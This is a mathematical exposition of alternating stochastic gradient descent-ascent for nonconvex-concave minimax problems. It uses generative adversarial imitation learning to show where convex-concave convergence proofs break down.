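# Convergence of alternating stochastic gradient descent-ascent on nonconvex-concave minimax problems, with generative adversarial imitation learning as the main case

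## Minimax problems, gradient updates and adversarial imitation learning

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem in which one set of variables makes an objective as small as possible while a second set makes the same objective as large as possible:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\; f(x,y).$$

The minimising variable x is the outer variable, and the maximising variable y, which ranges over a set 𝒴, is the inner one. The order matters because y responds to an x that is already fixed. Two children face such a problem when one cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If the cut leaves a fraction x on the left and 1 − x on the right, the chooser takes the larger piece, so the cutter loses least by cutting at x = ½.

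The mathematics of minimax problems goes back to von Neumann's work on games in 1928. These problems became common in machine learning after Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one neural network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) lists robust optimisation, adversarial attacks and debates between language models among current uses. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) applies the idea to behaviour. One set of parameters describes how an agent acts, and the other scores how its behaviour differs from an expert's.

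### Curvature, smoothness and the value function

Let the chooser in the cake example take the left piece with probability y, a number between 0 and 1. The chooser's expected share is then

$$f(x,y)=xy+(1-x)(1-y).$$

The value function Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) is the objective for the outer variable x when the inner variable y is chosen optimally for each x. In the cake example, Φ(x) is the larger of x and 1 − x, a V-shaped curve with a kink at ½. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) uses Φ to reduce the two-variable problem to minimising Φ over x alone.

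A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with x². It is concave if the line never runs above the graph, as with −x². A straight line is both, so the cake objective is convex in x and concave in y, or convex-concave. The objective y·sin x is concave in y for every fixed x but not convex in x, which makes the problem nonconvex-concave.

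Strong concavity asks for more: the graph must bend away from its tangents at a guaranteed pace. A function g is strongly concave with constant μ > 0 if, for all points u and v,

$$g(v)\le g(u)+\langle\nabla g(u),\,v-u\rangle-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|v-u\|^2 .$$

The function −y² satisfies this with μ = 2, but a straight line does not satisfy it for any positive μ. This difference affects how the best response moves. In the plain cake problem, the chooser's best y jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes ½. Subtracting (y − ½)² from the objective makes the best response y = x, which moves gradually, and Φ becomes ½ + (x − ½)², which no longer has a kink.

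A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For x² that constant is 2. The function |x| has no such constant because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The condition number κ = L/μ is the ratio of the largest curvature anywhere in the objective to the smallest curvature guaranteed in the inner variable. The modified cake problem is very easy, with L = 1 + √5 and μ = 2, so κ is about 1.6. For the inner objective −½(y₁² + 100y₂²), κ is 100. Progress is slow because a step short enough to be safe in the steep direction, y₂, hardly moves along the flat one, y₁.

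### Simultaneous, alternating and stochastic updates

The gradient of f points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) moves x a small step against its gradient and y a small step along its own, with step sizes η_x and η_y. In the simultaneous version both players use gradients from the old point:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_x\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal Y}\big(y_t+\eta_y\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t)\big).$$

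The symbol Π stands for projection, which puts y back at the nearest allowed point if the step has carried it outside 𝒴. In the alternating version the second player's gradient already takes the first player's move into account:

$$y_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal Y}\big(y_t+\eta_y\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t)\big),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_x\nabla_x f(x_t,y_{t+1}).$$

Either player may update first. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) update x first in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, while the imitation-learning algorithms below update y first.

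Simultaneous and alternating updates can behave very differently over many iterations, even when they almost agree after one. For example, suppose f(x, y) = xy with no constraints, the starting point is (1, 1) and both step sizes are 0.1. The simultaneous update gives (0.9, 1.1) and the alternating one gives (0.89, 1.1). The simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from the solution (0, 0) by 1.01 at every iteration, so its iterates spiral outwards, while the alternating iterates stay bounded. Practitioners noticed the advantage of alternation long before theorists could explain it. Nan and colleagues describe it as a numerical trick that greatly sped up game solvers. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis base their convergence proof on alternating updates because simultaneous ones with equal step sizes can diverge in the games they study.

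Exact gradients are rarely available when f is an average over data or over an agent's random experience. A stochastic method (SGDA) replaces each gradient with an average over a mini-batch of M random samples ξ₁, …, ξ_M:

$$\hat g_x=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}G_x(x,y,\xi_i),\qquad \hat g_y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}G_y(x,y,\xi_i).$$

Analyses of such methods nearly always make two assumptions about the sampled gradient G = (G_x, G_y). It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true gradient. And its variance is bounded:

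$$\mathbb E\,\|G(x,y,\xi)-\nabla f(x,y)\|^2\le\sigma^2 .$$

Averaging M independent samples cuts the variance bound to σ²/M, so the typical error with a batch of 100 is a tenth of that with a single sample.

### Imitation learning as a minimax problem

At each moment an agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads, partly by chance, to the next state. For a self-driving car the state might hold its position, speed and surroundings, and the action might be a turn of the wheel. A policy π assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. A reward function r gives a number to every pair of state and action, and the long-run average reward of a policy is

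$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the algorithm searches for a policy that achieves a high reward. Imitation learning starts instead from expert demonstrations, and the learning signal is the discrepancy between the agent's behaviour and the expert's (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). This helps when a good reward is hard to write down but the behaviour is easy to show.

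The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning. Small errors lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. It avoids the compounding errors, but many of its algorithms solve a reinforcement-learning problem inside every iteration. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL to learn the policy directly, without that inner loop.

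Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\widehat{\mathbb E}_{\mathrm{expert}}[r]\Big).$$

The first term is the learner's average reward. The second is the expert's, computed as the plain average of r over n recorded trajectories of T steps each. ℛ is the set of allowed reward functions. The value function is therefore the largest gap in average reward between learner and expert over all functions in ℛ, and if it is zero, no function in ℛ separates the two.

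The policy minimises this objective, so r works as a penalty here, although it is called a reward. Suppose r equals 1 when the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise, and the learner is outside 20% of the time and the expert 5%. The objective is then 0.15, and the policy lowers it by staying in the lane more. Chen and colleagues define the gap for classes ℛ that contain −r whenever they contain r, so the choice of sign does not affect the gap. Ho and Ermon call r a cost. Their original version also uses a different inner player, a classifier called the discriminator, which separates the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The two players alternate in the same way in both versions.

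An algorithm adjusts numbers, so the policy gets parameters ω (the outer variable) and the reward parameters θ (the inner one). For their convergence analysis Chen and colleagues use rewards of the form θᵀg(s, a), where g is a fixed list of features of the state and action, keep θ within a ball of radius B, and add two regularising terms:

$$F(\omega,\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\omega}[r_\theta]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r_\theta]-\lambda H(\pi_\omega)-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

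H is typically an entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets its weight. The last term makes F strongly concave in θ with constant μ. The objective is not convex in ω, because changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits.

Each alternating iteration updates the reward parameters θ first. The gradient of F in θ is the learner's average features minus the expert's, minus μθ, so the update puts more weight on whatever the learner does more often than the expert. In the lane example, starting from θ = 0, the weight on "outside the lane" rises by 0.15 times the step size. The policy update then uses the new θ and sampled behaviour to estimate which actions lead to high penalties in the long run, and makes those actions less probable.

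Finding the best θ before each policy update is avoided mainly because it takes too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that fully optimising the discriminator in the training loop would be computationally prohibitive and would overfit a finite dataset. They instead alternated single steps on the discriminator and the generator, the option requiring the least computation, and expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. Ho and Ermon used a similar method for GAIL, taking one gradient step on the discriminator and then one policy step, with a limit on how far the policy could move.

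One-for-one alternation between discriminator and policy updates describes most, but not all, later practice. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents, using equal numbers of batches for the discriminator and policy in most experiments. Doubling the discriminator's share helped slightly on tasks with a simulated robot hand. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) instead uses several policy updates for each discriminator update. On two simulated running tasks, it updates the discriminator once every 50 training steps, and updating it every 10 brought no further gain. All these schemes are single-loop methods, which take a small fixed number of steps per iteration, whereas stage-wise methods solve the inner problem to a set precision before every outer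 step.

### How to count the cost

When Φ is not convex, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation of its lowest point in general. The usual target is a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, or an approximate one:

$$\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Minimax problems have several versions of this condition, some stronger than others. In all of them, the tolerance ε will bound the norm of a gradient, not the squared norm.

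The computation required can be measured by the iteration count N, which is the number of rounds of updates, or by the number of gradient samples, which is N times the samples drawn per round. For GAIL, the number of samples is often the greater concern, since the policy's samples come from running the agent in its environment. Theorists report how either number grows as ε shrinks, usually as a power of 1/ε. If N is proportional to ε⁻⁴, halving ε multiplies the number of iterations by 2⁴ = 16. With a constant of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 takes 10,000 iterations, 0.05 takes 160,000, and 0.01 takes 100 million. Equivalently, the error falls like N^(−1/4). Any such power law is a sublinear rate. A geometric rate is far faster, because each halving of the error takes the same number of extra iterations.

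Comparing papers requires knowing whether their tolerance bounds the norm or the squared norm. Chen and colleagues bound the squared norm by ε, and need on the order of 1/ε iterations with batches of roughly 1/ε samples. Bounding the norm itself by ε means replacing their ε with ε², which gives on the order of ε⁻² iterations, batches of roughly ε⁻² samples, and ε⁻⁴ samples in total. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved that even ordinary nonconvex minimisation needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples in the worst case if the method has access only to unbiased gradients of bounded variance. Plain stochastic gradient descent achieves this rate.

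Three questions remain. The first is under what conditions alternating mini-batch steps reach a stationary point, and how fast. The classical proofs do not cover the updates that practitioners run, because the GAIL objective is not convex-concave. The second is whether solving the inner problem almost exactly before each outer step would take fewer gradient samples. The third, which matters in practice, is when a stationary point is also a good policy. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game with pegs and a ball, GAIL trained stably and the discriminator ended at 55–60% accuracy, close to chance, but the resulting policy played poorly.

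## Why the imitation objective is not convex-concave

The GAIL objective F(ω, θ) is not convex in the policy parameters ω for practically every kind of trainable policy. It is concave in the reward parameters θ when the reward is linear in θ, but usually not when the reward is a neural network.

The same imitation problem becomes convex-concave when written in terms of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Ho and Ermon relied on that form when they derived GAIL.

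### The problem in terms of visit frequencies

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, for every pair (s, a):

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

In the lane example, the entries for states outside the lane add up to 0.20 for the learner and 0.05 for the expert. (Ho and Ermon use a discounted count, which gives early visits more weight. The properties below hold for both.) The average reward is a weighted sum of these shares,

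$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

so for any fixed reward function it is linear in d_π.

Convex minimisation also needs a convex set to search over. Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, because an agent cannot be in a state more often than it arrives there. The valid tables are non-negative, sum to 1, and satisfy for every state s

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

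where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The left side is the time spent in s and the right side is the rate of arrival. These conditions are linear, so the average of two valid tables is again valid. Each table also determines a policy, through division by the total for the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

Only in states that the agent never visits does the division leave the policy open.

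Ho and Ermon prove that the entropy H is strictly concave in the occupancy measure d, so the remaining term, −λH, is convex. The objective is therefore convex in d for a fixed reward, and linear in the reward values r(s, a) for a fixed d. This structure let Ho and Ermon exchange the minimum and the maximum, and then prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly, as long as nothing restricts or penalises the reward function.

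### One state and two actions

GAIL's training algorithm adjusts ω, not d_π, and the smallest possible example already shows the difference. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the policy takes the first action with probability σ(ω) = 1/(1 + e^(−ω)). This is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. The expert takes the first action 90% of the time. If the reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the other, the objective is

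$$f(\omega,\theta)=\theta\,(\sigma(\omega)-0.9).$$

The objective is linear in the probability σ but not convex in ω. For θ = 1, σ is 0.5 at ω = 0 and 0.982 at ω = 4. The average of these values is 0.741, but σ is 0.881 at the midpoint ω = 2. A convex function's value at the midpoint cannot exceed that average. For θ = −1, convexity fails at negative ω. The function −σ is −0.119 at ω = −2, which is above −0.259, the average of its values at −4 and 0.

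The logistic function is the two-action case of the softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides the results by their sum to obtain probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that expected reward can fail to be concave in the softmax parameters even with a single state. Concavity is the relevant property there because the goal is to maximise reward. The paper also shows that expected reward is smooth in these parameters, with constant 5/2, when rewards are between 0 and 1.

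The same failure occurs for every policy whose parameters can take any real value, including neural networks. A convex function on all of Euclidean space that is bounded above must be constant, because if it rose anywhere along a line, convexity would force it to keep rising at least as fast. For every θ, the objective is bounded above in ω, since the average penalty is at most the largest single penalty and, with finitely many actions, −λH is at most zero. The objective therefore cannot be convex in ω unless ω has no effect on it.

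### Two steps

The nonconvexity in that example comes from the logistic function, and using the action probability itself as the parameter would remove it. This fix does not work when a task has more than one step.

Consider a two-step episode in which the right action in state 1 leads to state 2 and the wrong one leads to a dead end. The only reward is 1, for taking the right action in state 2. A policy that takes the right action with probability p₁ in state 1 and p₂ in state 2 has expected reward p₁p₂. The policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, since each gets one step wrong. Their midpoint (½, ½) scores 0.25, whereas convexity would require at most 0.

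Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2019) use the same product to prove that the reinforcement learning objective need not be concave. They compare the policies (¾, ¾) and (¼, ¼), which score 9/16 and 1/16. The average is 5/16, but the midpoint policy (½, ½) scores only 4/16. They also choose softmax parameters for the first two policies whose midpoint gives (½, ½), so the same calculation covers both the direct and softmax parameterizations.

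The product p₁p₂ is thus neither convex nor concave. Both failures matter for GAIL, because the inner player can usually reverse the sign of the reward. For the objective to be convex-concave, the average reward would have to be convex for both signs, and therefore linear.

Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, trace the nonconvexity to these products. The probability of a whole trajectory multiplies the probabilities of all its actions. Many policy optimisers avoid the products by pretending that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, which leaves an approximation that is linear in the action probabilities. In the two-step task, starting from (½, ½), the approximation is

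$$\tfrac12p_1+\tfrac12p_2-\tfrac14 .$$

The approximation is accurate near (½, ½), but it gives the policy (1, 0) a score of ¼ when the true score is 0. This is one reason to keep each policy step short, as Ho and Ermon do with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Using a convex approximation at each step does not make the whole problem convex.

Deshmukh and colleagues also try another change of variables, the logarithm of the ratio between new and old action probabilities. It turns the products into exponentials of sums and the exact objective into a difference of two convex functions. That structure helps in designing updates, but finding the global optimum of such a difference is NP-hard in general.

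### Averaging visits and averaging parameters

Occupancy measures do not have this problem because averaging them differs from averaging parameters. The table gives the expected number of times per episode that each policy takes each action in the two-step task. Dividing these counts by two, the episode length, gives the expected fraction of steps on which the policy takes each action.

| State and action | Policy (1, 0) | Policy (0, 1) | Average of the two measures | Policy (½, ½) |
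|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, right | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1, wrong | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| State 2, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| State 2, wrong | 1 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

The expected reward is the measure's entry for the right action in state 2, so it is linear in the measure, and averaging the two measures gives the average of the two scores, which is 0. Dividing the averaged measure by its state totals gives the policy (½, 0), not (½, ½). This policy behaves like an agent that flips a coin before the episode and then follows one of the two original policies throughout. The policy (0, 1) would take the right action in state 2 but never gets there, so that choice doesn't affect the averaged measure. Averaging the parameters combines that choice with the other policy's ability to reach state 2, which gives a nonzero score even though both original policies score 0.

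A problem is hidden convex if an invertible change of variables makes it convex. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) give imitation as an example. In both, the objective is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. This divergence is convex in the learner's measure but generally not in the policy. Some proofs use this hidden convexity to show convergence to optimal policies.

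An algorithm that searched over occupancy measures directly would need one variable for every state-action pair. In Ho and Ermon's largest task, a simulated humanoid, each observation has 376 continuous numbers and each action has 17, so these variables could not be enumerated. Their policy network for this task has only about 50,000 weights. The linear conditions on d also contain the transition probabilities P, which a learner in an unfamiliar environment does not know. Finally, most entries of the expert's measure would be zero when estimated from a finite set of demonstrations, so exact matching would require the learner to avoid every state missing from them.

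The practical alternative is to change the occupancy measure indirectly, by changing the policy. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the map from policy parameters to occupancy measures as highly non-convex, particularly in deep reinforcement learning. The problem is still convex in the occupancy measure, but the training algorithm updates the policy parameters.

### When the objective is concave in the reward parameters

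For a fixed policy, the part of the objective that involves the reward is

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\pi(s,a)-d_{\mathrm{expert}}(s,a)\big)\,r_\theta(s,a).$$

This is linear in the reward function itself. Whether it is concave in θ depends on how r_θ varies with θ.

With a reward θᵀg(s, a) built from fixed features g, the sum becomes θᵀ(𝔼_π[g] − 𝔼_expert[g]), which is linear in θ and therefore concave. A quadratic penalty on θ makes it strongly concave. Without the penalty, the best θ in a ball of radius B points in the direction of the difference between the learner's and the expert's average features, and the value function is B times the norm of that difference. Ho and Ermon note that for B = 1 this is feature expectation matching, an older imitation method.

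A reward that is concave in θ does not guarantee an objective that is concave in θ. The expert's average reward enters with a minus sign, so it contributes a convex term that something else must outweigh. In *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) allow nonlinear rewards by assuming that the whole objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters, and they point to regularising terms as the usual way to achieve this.

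Neural networks can defeat this remedy. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the commonest building block, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x equal 1 when the car is outside its lane and 0 when it is inside, and let the reward be the tiny network v·max(wx, 0) with weights w and v. With the visit shares given above, the objective is

$$0.15\,v\,\max(w,0).$$

This is 0.15 at (w, v) = (1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1), so concavity requires at least 0.075 at the midpoint (0, 0), but the value there is 0. Weights in successive layers multiply, just as probabilities in successive steps do. Even with v held at 1, the slope in w jumps from 0 to 0.15 at w = 0, and no quadratic penalty, however large, removes this kink.

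Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, use two-layer ReLU networks for both the policy and the reward, and train only the first layer's weights W. Up to a constant factor, the reward is Wᵀφ_W(s, a). This is not linear in W, because the features φ_W also depend on W, which determines which units are active for a given input. They describe the resulting problem as nonconvex-nonconcave.

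Freezing the reward network's features restores concavity because the reward is then linear in the trained parameters. Chen and colleagues built a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, left those layers at their random initial values and trained only the last layer. On three simulated control tasks, training the full network gave slightly better policies but tended to be unstable and took longer to converge.

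Keeping the objective concave narrows the set of rewards, and how much this hurts performance varies by task. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL, using a neural-network classifier, with feature expectation matching on several simulated robots. With four expert trajectories on the one-legged Hopper, feature matching was nearly as good, scoring 3,572 against 3,614. On the four-legged Ant it scored −2,053, far below the −70 of random actions, while GAIL reached 3,187. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity, but it does show why practitioners were willing to give up linear rewards.

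*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves fast statistical rates for adversarial imitation with a quadratic penalty on the reward and a convex reward class. A convex class contains the average of any two of its members. The rewards that a ReLU network of fixed size can represent do not generally form such a class.

### The original classifier loss

In Ho and Ermon's own version of GAIL, the discriminator's output D(s, a) lies between 0 and 1 and is high for pairs typical of the learner. Leaving out the entropy, the objective is

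$$\mathbb E_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\mathrm{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

As before, for a fixed classifier, log D(s, a) is a penalty on each state-action pair, so the objective is linear in the occupancy measure. It is not convex in the policy parameters, for the reasons already given.

On the classifier's side, both logarithms are concave in D, and both averages enter with a plus sign. The objective is therefore concave in the table of classifier outputs. In practice D = σ(h), where h is a score that depends on the parameters θ. The two terms become

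$$\log\sigma(h)=-\log(1+e^{-h}),\qquad \log(1-\sigma(h))=-\log(1+e^{h}),$$

and both are concave in h. If h = θᵀg(s, a) with fixed features, the objective is concave in θ. This is ordinary logistic regression. The concavity is weak for confident classifiers, however. The curvature of each term is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) in size, which is 0.25 at h = 0 but only 0.007 at h = 5, so without a penalty or a bound on the scores there is no positive constant μ.

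A network score breaks concavity here too. Use the same tiny network as before, h = v·max(wx, 0), in the lane example. The part of the objective that depends on the weights is

$$0.20\log\sigma(h)+0.05\log(1-\sigma(h)),\qquad h=v\max(w,0).$$

It equals −0.128 at (1, 1) and −0.173 at (−1, −1), so the average is −0.151. At the midpoint (0, 0) it equals −0.173, which is below the average. Ho and Ermon avoid this difficulty in their theory by letting the cost take any value at each state-action pair. They state that their regulariser must be convex over all such cost functions, not over a small set of parameters. Their algorithm, however, updates the weights of a network.

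### Which parameterisation gives which problem

The table combines the two sides. "Linear" covers both a reward θᵀg and a classifier whose score is θᵀg, with fixed features g. The entries describe the general case, and particular tasks can be easier. Chen and colleagues' convergence analysis belongs in the bottom row of the "linear" column. Guan and colleagues also study nonconvex-concave problems, including the version whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

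| What the policy player adjusts | Linear reward or classifier score | Neural-network reward or classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy measure | convex-concave | convex-nonconcave |
| Action probabilities, one-step task | convex-concave | convex-nonconcave |
| Action probabilities, task with several steps | nonconvex-concave | nonconvex-nonconcave |
| Softmax parameters or network weights | nonconvex-concave | nonconvex-nonconcave |

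## What convex-concave proofs rely on and where they fail

GAIL is nonconvex-concave when the reward is linear in its parameters, but the classical guarantees for descent-ascent cover only convex-concave problems. Two lines of their short proof require f to be convex in x. The proof also bounds the duality gap, which is no longer a sensible target without that convexity.

### The duality gap

A pair (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, if neither player can gain by moving alone:

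$$f(x^*,y)\le f(x^*,y^*)\le f(x,y^*)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X,\;y\in\mathcal Y.$$

The duality gap measures how far a pair is from this condition. It is the value function Φ minus its counterpart for the other player, Ψ, which is the lowest value the outer player can reach against a fixed y:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)=\Phi(x)-\Psi(y),\qquad \Psi(y)=\min_{z\in\mathcal X}f(z,y).$$

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. It is never negative, and it is zero only at saddle points. The value f(x, y) is a poor substitute because infinitely many other pairs can share the saddle point's value, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out. For f = xy on [−1, 1]², the saddle point (0, 0) and the pair (0, 1) both have value 0, but the duality gap at (0, 1) is 1.

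Suppose both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size η for T iterations and then report their average positions x̄ and ȳ. If f is convex-concave and both sets are convex and bounded, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

D² is the sum of the squared diameters of 𝒳 and 𝒴, and G is an upper bound on the norm of the combined gradient. *Alternating Subgradient Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2023) credits Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009) with this averaging scheme. Longer steps shrink the first term, which reflects the starting point, but increase the second, which reflects overshooting. The bound is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG/√T, so guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations. For example, with D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best step size is η = 0.01, which makes each term 0.005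 and the bound 0.01.

### The proof, line by line

The argument below follows lecture notes by Chen (2019), *Subgradient methods*. Fix any pair (x, y) for comparison, and let g_t and h_t be the gradients of f in x and in y at the point (x_t, y_t). The update of x satisfies

$$\|x_{t+1}-x\|^2\le\|x_t-x\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,\,x_t-x\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Projection onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of that set, and the rest follows from expanding the square. This line requires 𝒳 to be convex but assumes nothing about f.

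The update of y satisfies a matching inequality. Adding the two and summing over t cancels all the distances except the first and the last, which leaves

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big[\langle g_t,\,x_t-x\rangle+\langle h_t,\,y-y_t\rangle\Big]\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

The right side is already the final bound. As Chen remarks, the proof has not yet used the convexity or concavity of f, so the same inequality holds for GAIL when its parameters and gradients are bounded.

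Convexity enters with the gradient inequality. A convex function never runs below its tangents and a concave one never runs above them, so

$$f(x_t,y_t)-f(x,y_t)\le\langle g_t,\,x_t-x\rangle,\qquad f(x_t,y)-f(x_t,y_t)\le\langle h_t,\,y-y_t\rangle .$$

Their sum bounds f(x_t, y) − f(x, y_t) by the expression in square brackets. This turns a statement about gradients into one about values.

Jensen's inequality then moves from the iterates to their average. A convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, and for a concave function the order is reversed:

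$$f(\bar x,y)\le\frac1T\sum_t f(x_t,y),\qquad f(x,\bar y)\ge\frac1T\sum_t f(x,y_t).$$

Together these lines bound f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ) for every comparison pair (x, y). This difference equals the duality gap when y is the best response to x̄ and x is the best response to ȳ.

A bound that tends to zero is possible only if a pair with zero gap can exist. The gap splits into three parts:

$$\big[\Phi(x)-\min\Phi\big]+\big[\max\Psi-\Psi(y)\big]+\big[\min\Phi-\max\Psi\big].$$

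The last bracket is min-max minus max-min. It depends only on the problem, so no algorithm can reduce it. It is zero for a continuous convex-concave f on compact convex sets, by the minimax theorem. *Online Learning* proves a version of this theorem from the averaging argument. If averages can bring the gap as close to zero as desired, this difference must be zero. When min-max and max-min differ, some step of the proof must fail.

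Alternating updates and stochastic gradients do little harm in the convex-concave case. When f is smooth, alternating the updates means that one player's gradient is evaluated at a slightly different point, which adds a term proportional to η. If the stochastic gradients are unbiased and have bounded variance, the expected gap of suitably averaged iterates still falls like 1/√T.

### A point where the gap never shrinks

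The function f(x, y) = xy − x² on [−1, 1]² is nonconvex-concave because it is concave in x and linear in y. Its partial derivatives, y − 2x in x and x in y, both vanish at (0, 0), so descent-ascent started there never moves, and its average iterate is (0, 0) for every T. The duality gap at that point is 1, because with y fixed at 0, changing x from 0 to 1 or −1 lowers f from 0 to −1.

The proof fails at the gradient inequality. With comparison point x = 1, the left side is f(0, 0) − f(1, 0) = 1 and the right side is 0. A convex function has no lower value elsewhere if its gradient is zero, but −x² has zero gradient at x = 0 and decreases in both directions from there.

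Another starting point would not help. The value function is Φ(x) = |x| − x², whose minimum is 0, at x = −1, 0 and 1. The other player's counterpart is Ψ(y) = −1 − |y|, whose maximum is −1. Min-max is therefore 0 and max-min is −1, and the duality gap at any pair is

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)=|x|-x^2+1+|y|\;\ge\;1 .$$

The difference comes from which variable is fixed first. If y is fixed first, the best x is the endpoint of the interval with the opposite sign. If x is fixed first, y can be chosen to have the same sign, so the player choosing x can do no better than 0.

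The duality gap can also be large at an exact solution. At (1, 1), x minimises Φ and y is a best response to it, so the pair solves the min-max problem. Its duality gap is 2, because moving x to −1 with y held at 1 would lower f by 2. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call such a pair a global minimax point. One exists whenever f is continuous and both sets are compact, even if there is no saddle point. They argue that most machine-learning applications are sequential, with one player responding to a choice the other has already made. GAIL fits this description, since its value function is the largest difference in average reward for a fixed policy.

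### When averaging makes things worse

Jensen's inequality can fail even when every iterate is good. Let

$$f(x,y)=y(x^2-1)-\tfrac12y^2 ,$$

which is strongly concave in y with μ = 1. The best response is y = x² − 1, so Φ(x) = (x² − 1)²/2. Both x = 1 and x = −1 are minimisers with value 0. Their average is 0, where Φ is 0.5 and has a local maximum. If three quarters of the iterates sat at 1 and the rest at −1, the average would be 0.5. There Φ is about 0.28 and its slope is −0.75, so the average would not even be stationary. Iterates that stay within one convex valley do average well, but a proof cannot assume that they will.

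The logistic policy of the previous section has the same problem, since averaging its parameters does not average its action probabilities. In GAIL, one can avoid this by storing all the policies and picking one at random before each episode, which averages their occupancy measures instead of their parameters. Jensen's inequality then applies, but the gradient inequality in ω still does not hold, so the proof still fails.

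Most proofs for nonconvex problems do not average the iterates. Lin and colleagues analyse an algorithm that returns one iterate drawn uniformly at random from the run. If the mean of ‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² over the run is small, the gradient at that iterate is small in expectation. This guarantees that the run visits a nearly stationary point, but not that it ends at one.

### Monotonicity and the last iterate

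Many other convex-concave proofs use a property of the gradients called monotonicity. Let u = (x, y) and combine the two gradients, with the sign of the second reversed:

$$V(u)=\big(\nabla_xf(x,y),\,-\nabla_yf(x,y)\big).$$

Descent-ascent moves along −V. The operator V is monotone if, for all u and u′,

$$\langle V(u)-V(u'),\,u-u'\rangle\ge0 .$$

Adding four gradient inequalities shows that V is monotone whenever f is smooth and convex-concave. The direction −V(u) therefore makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction from u to any saddle point.

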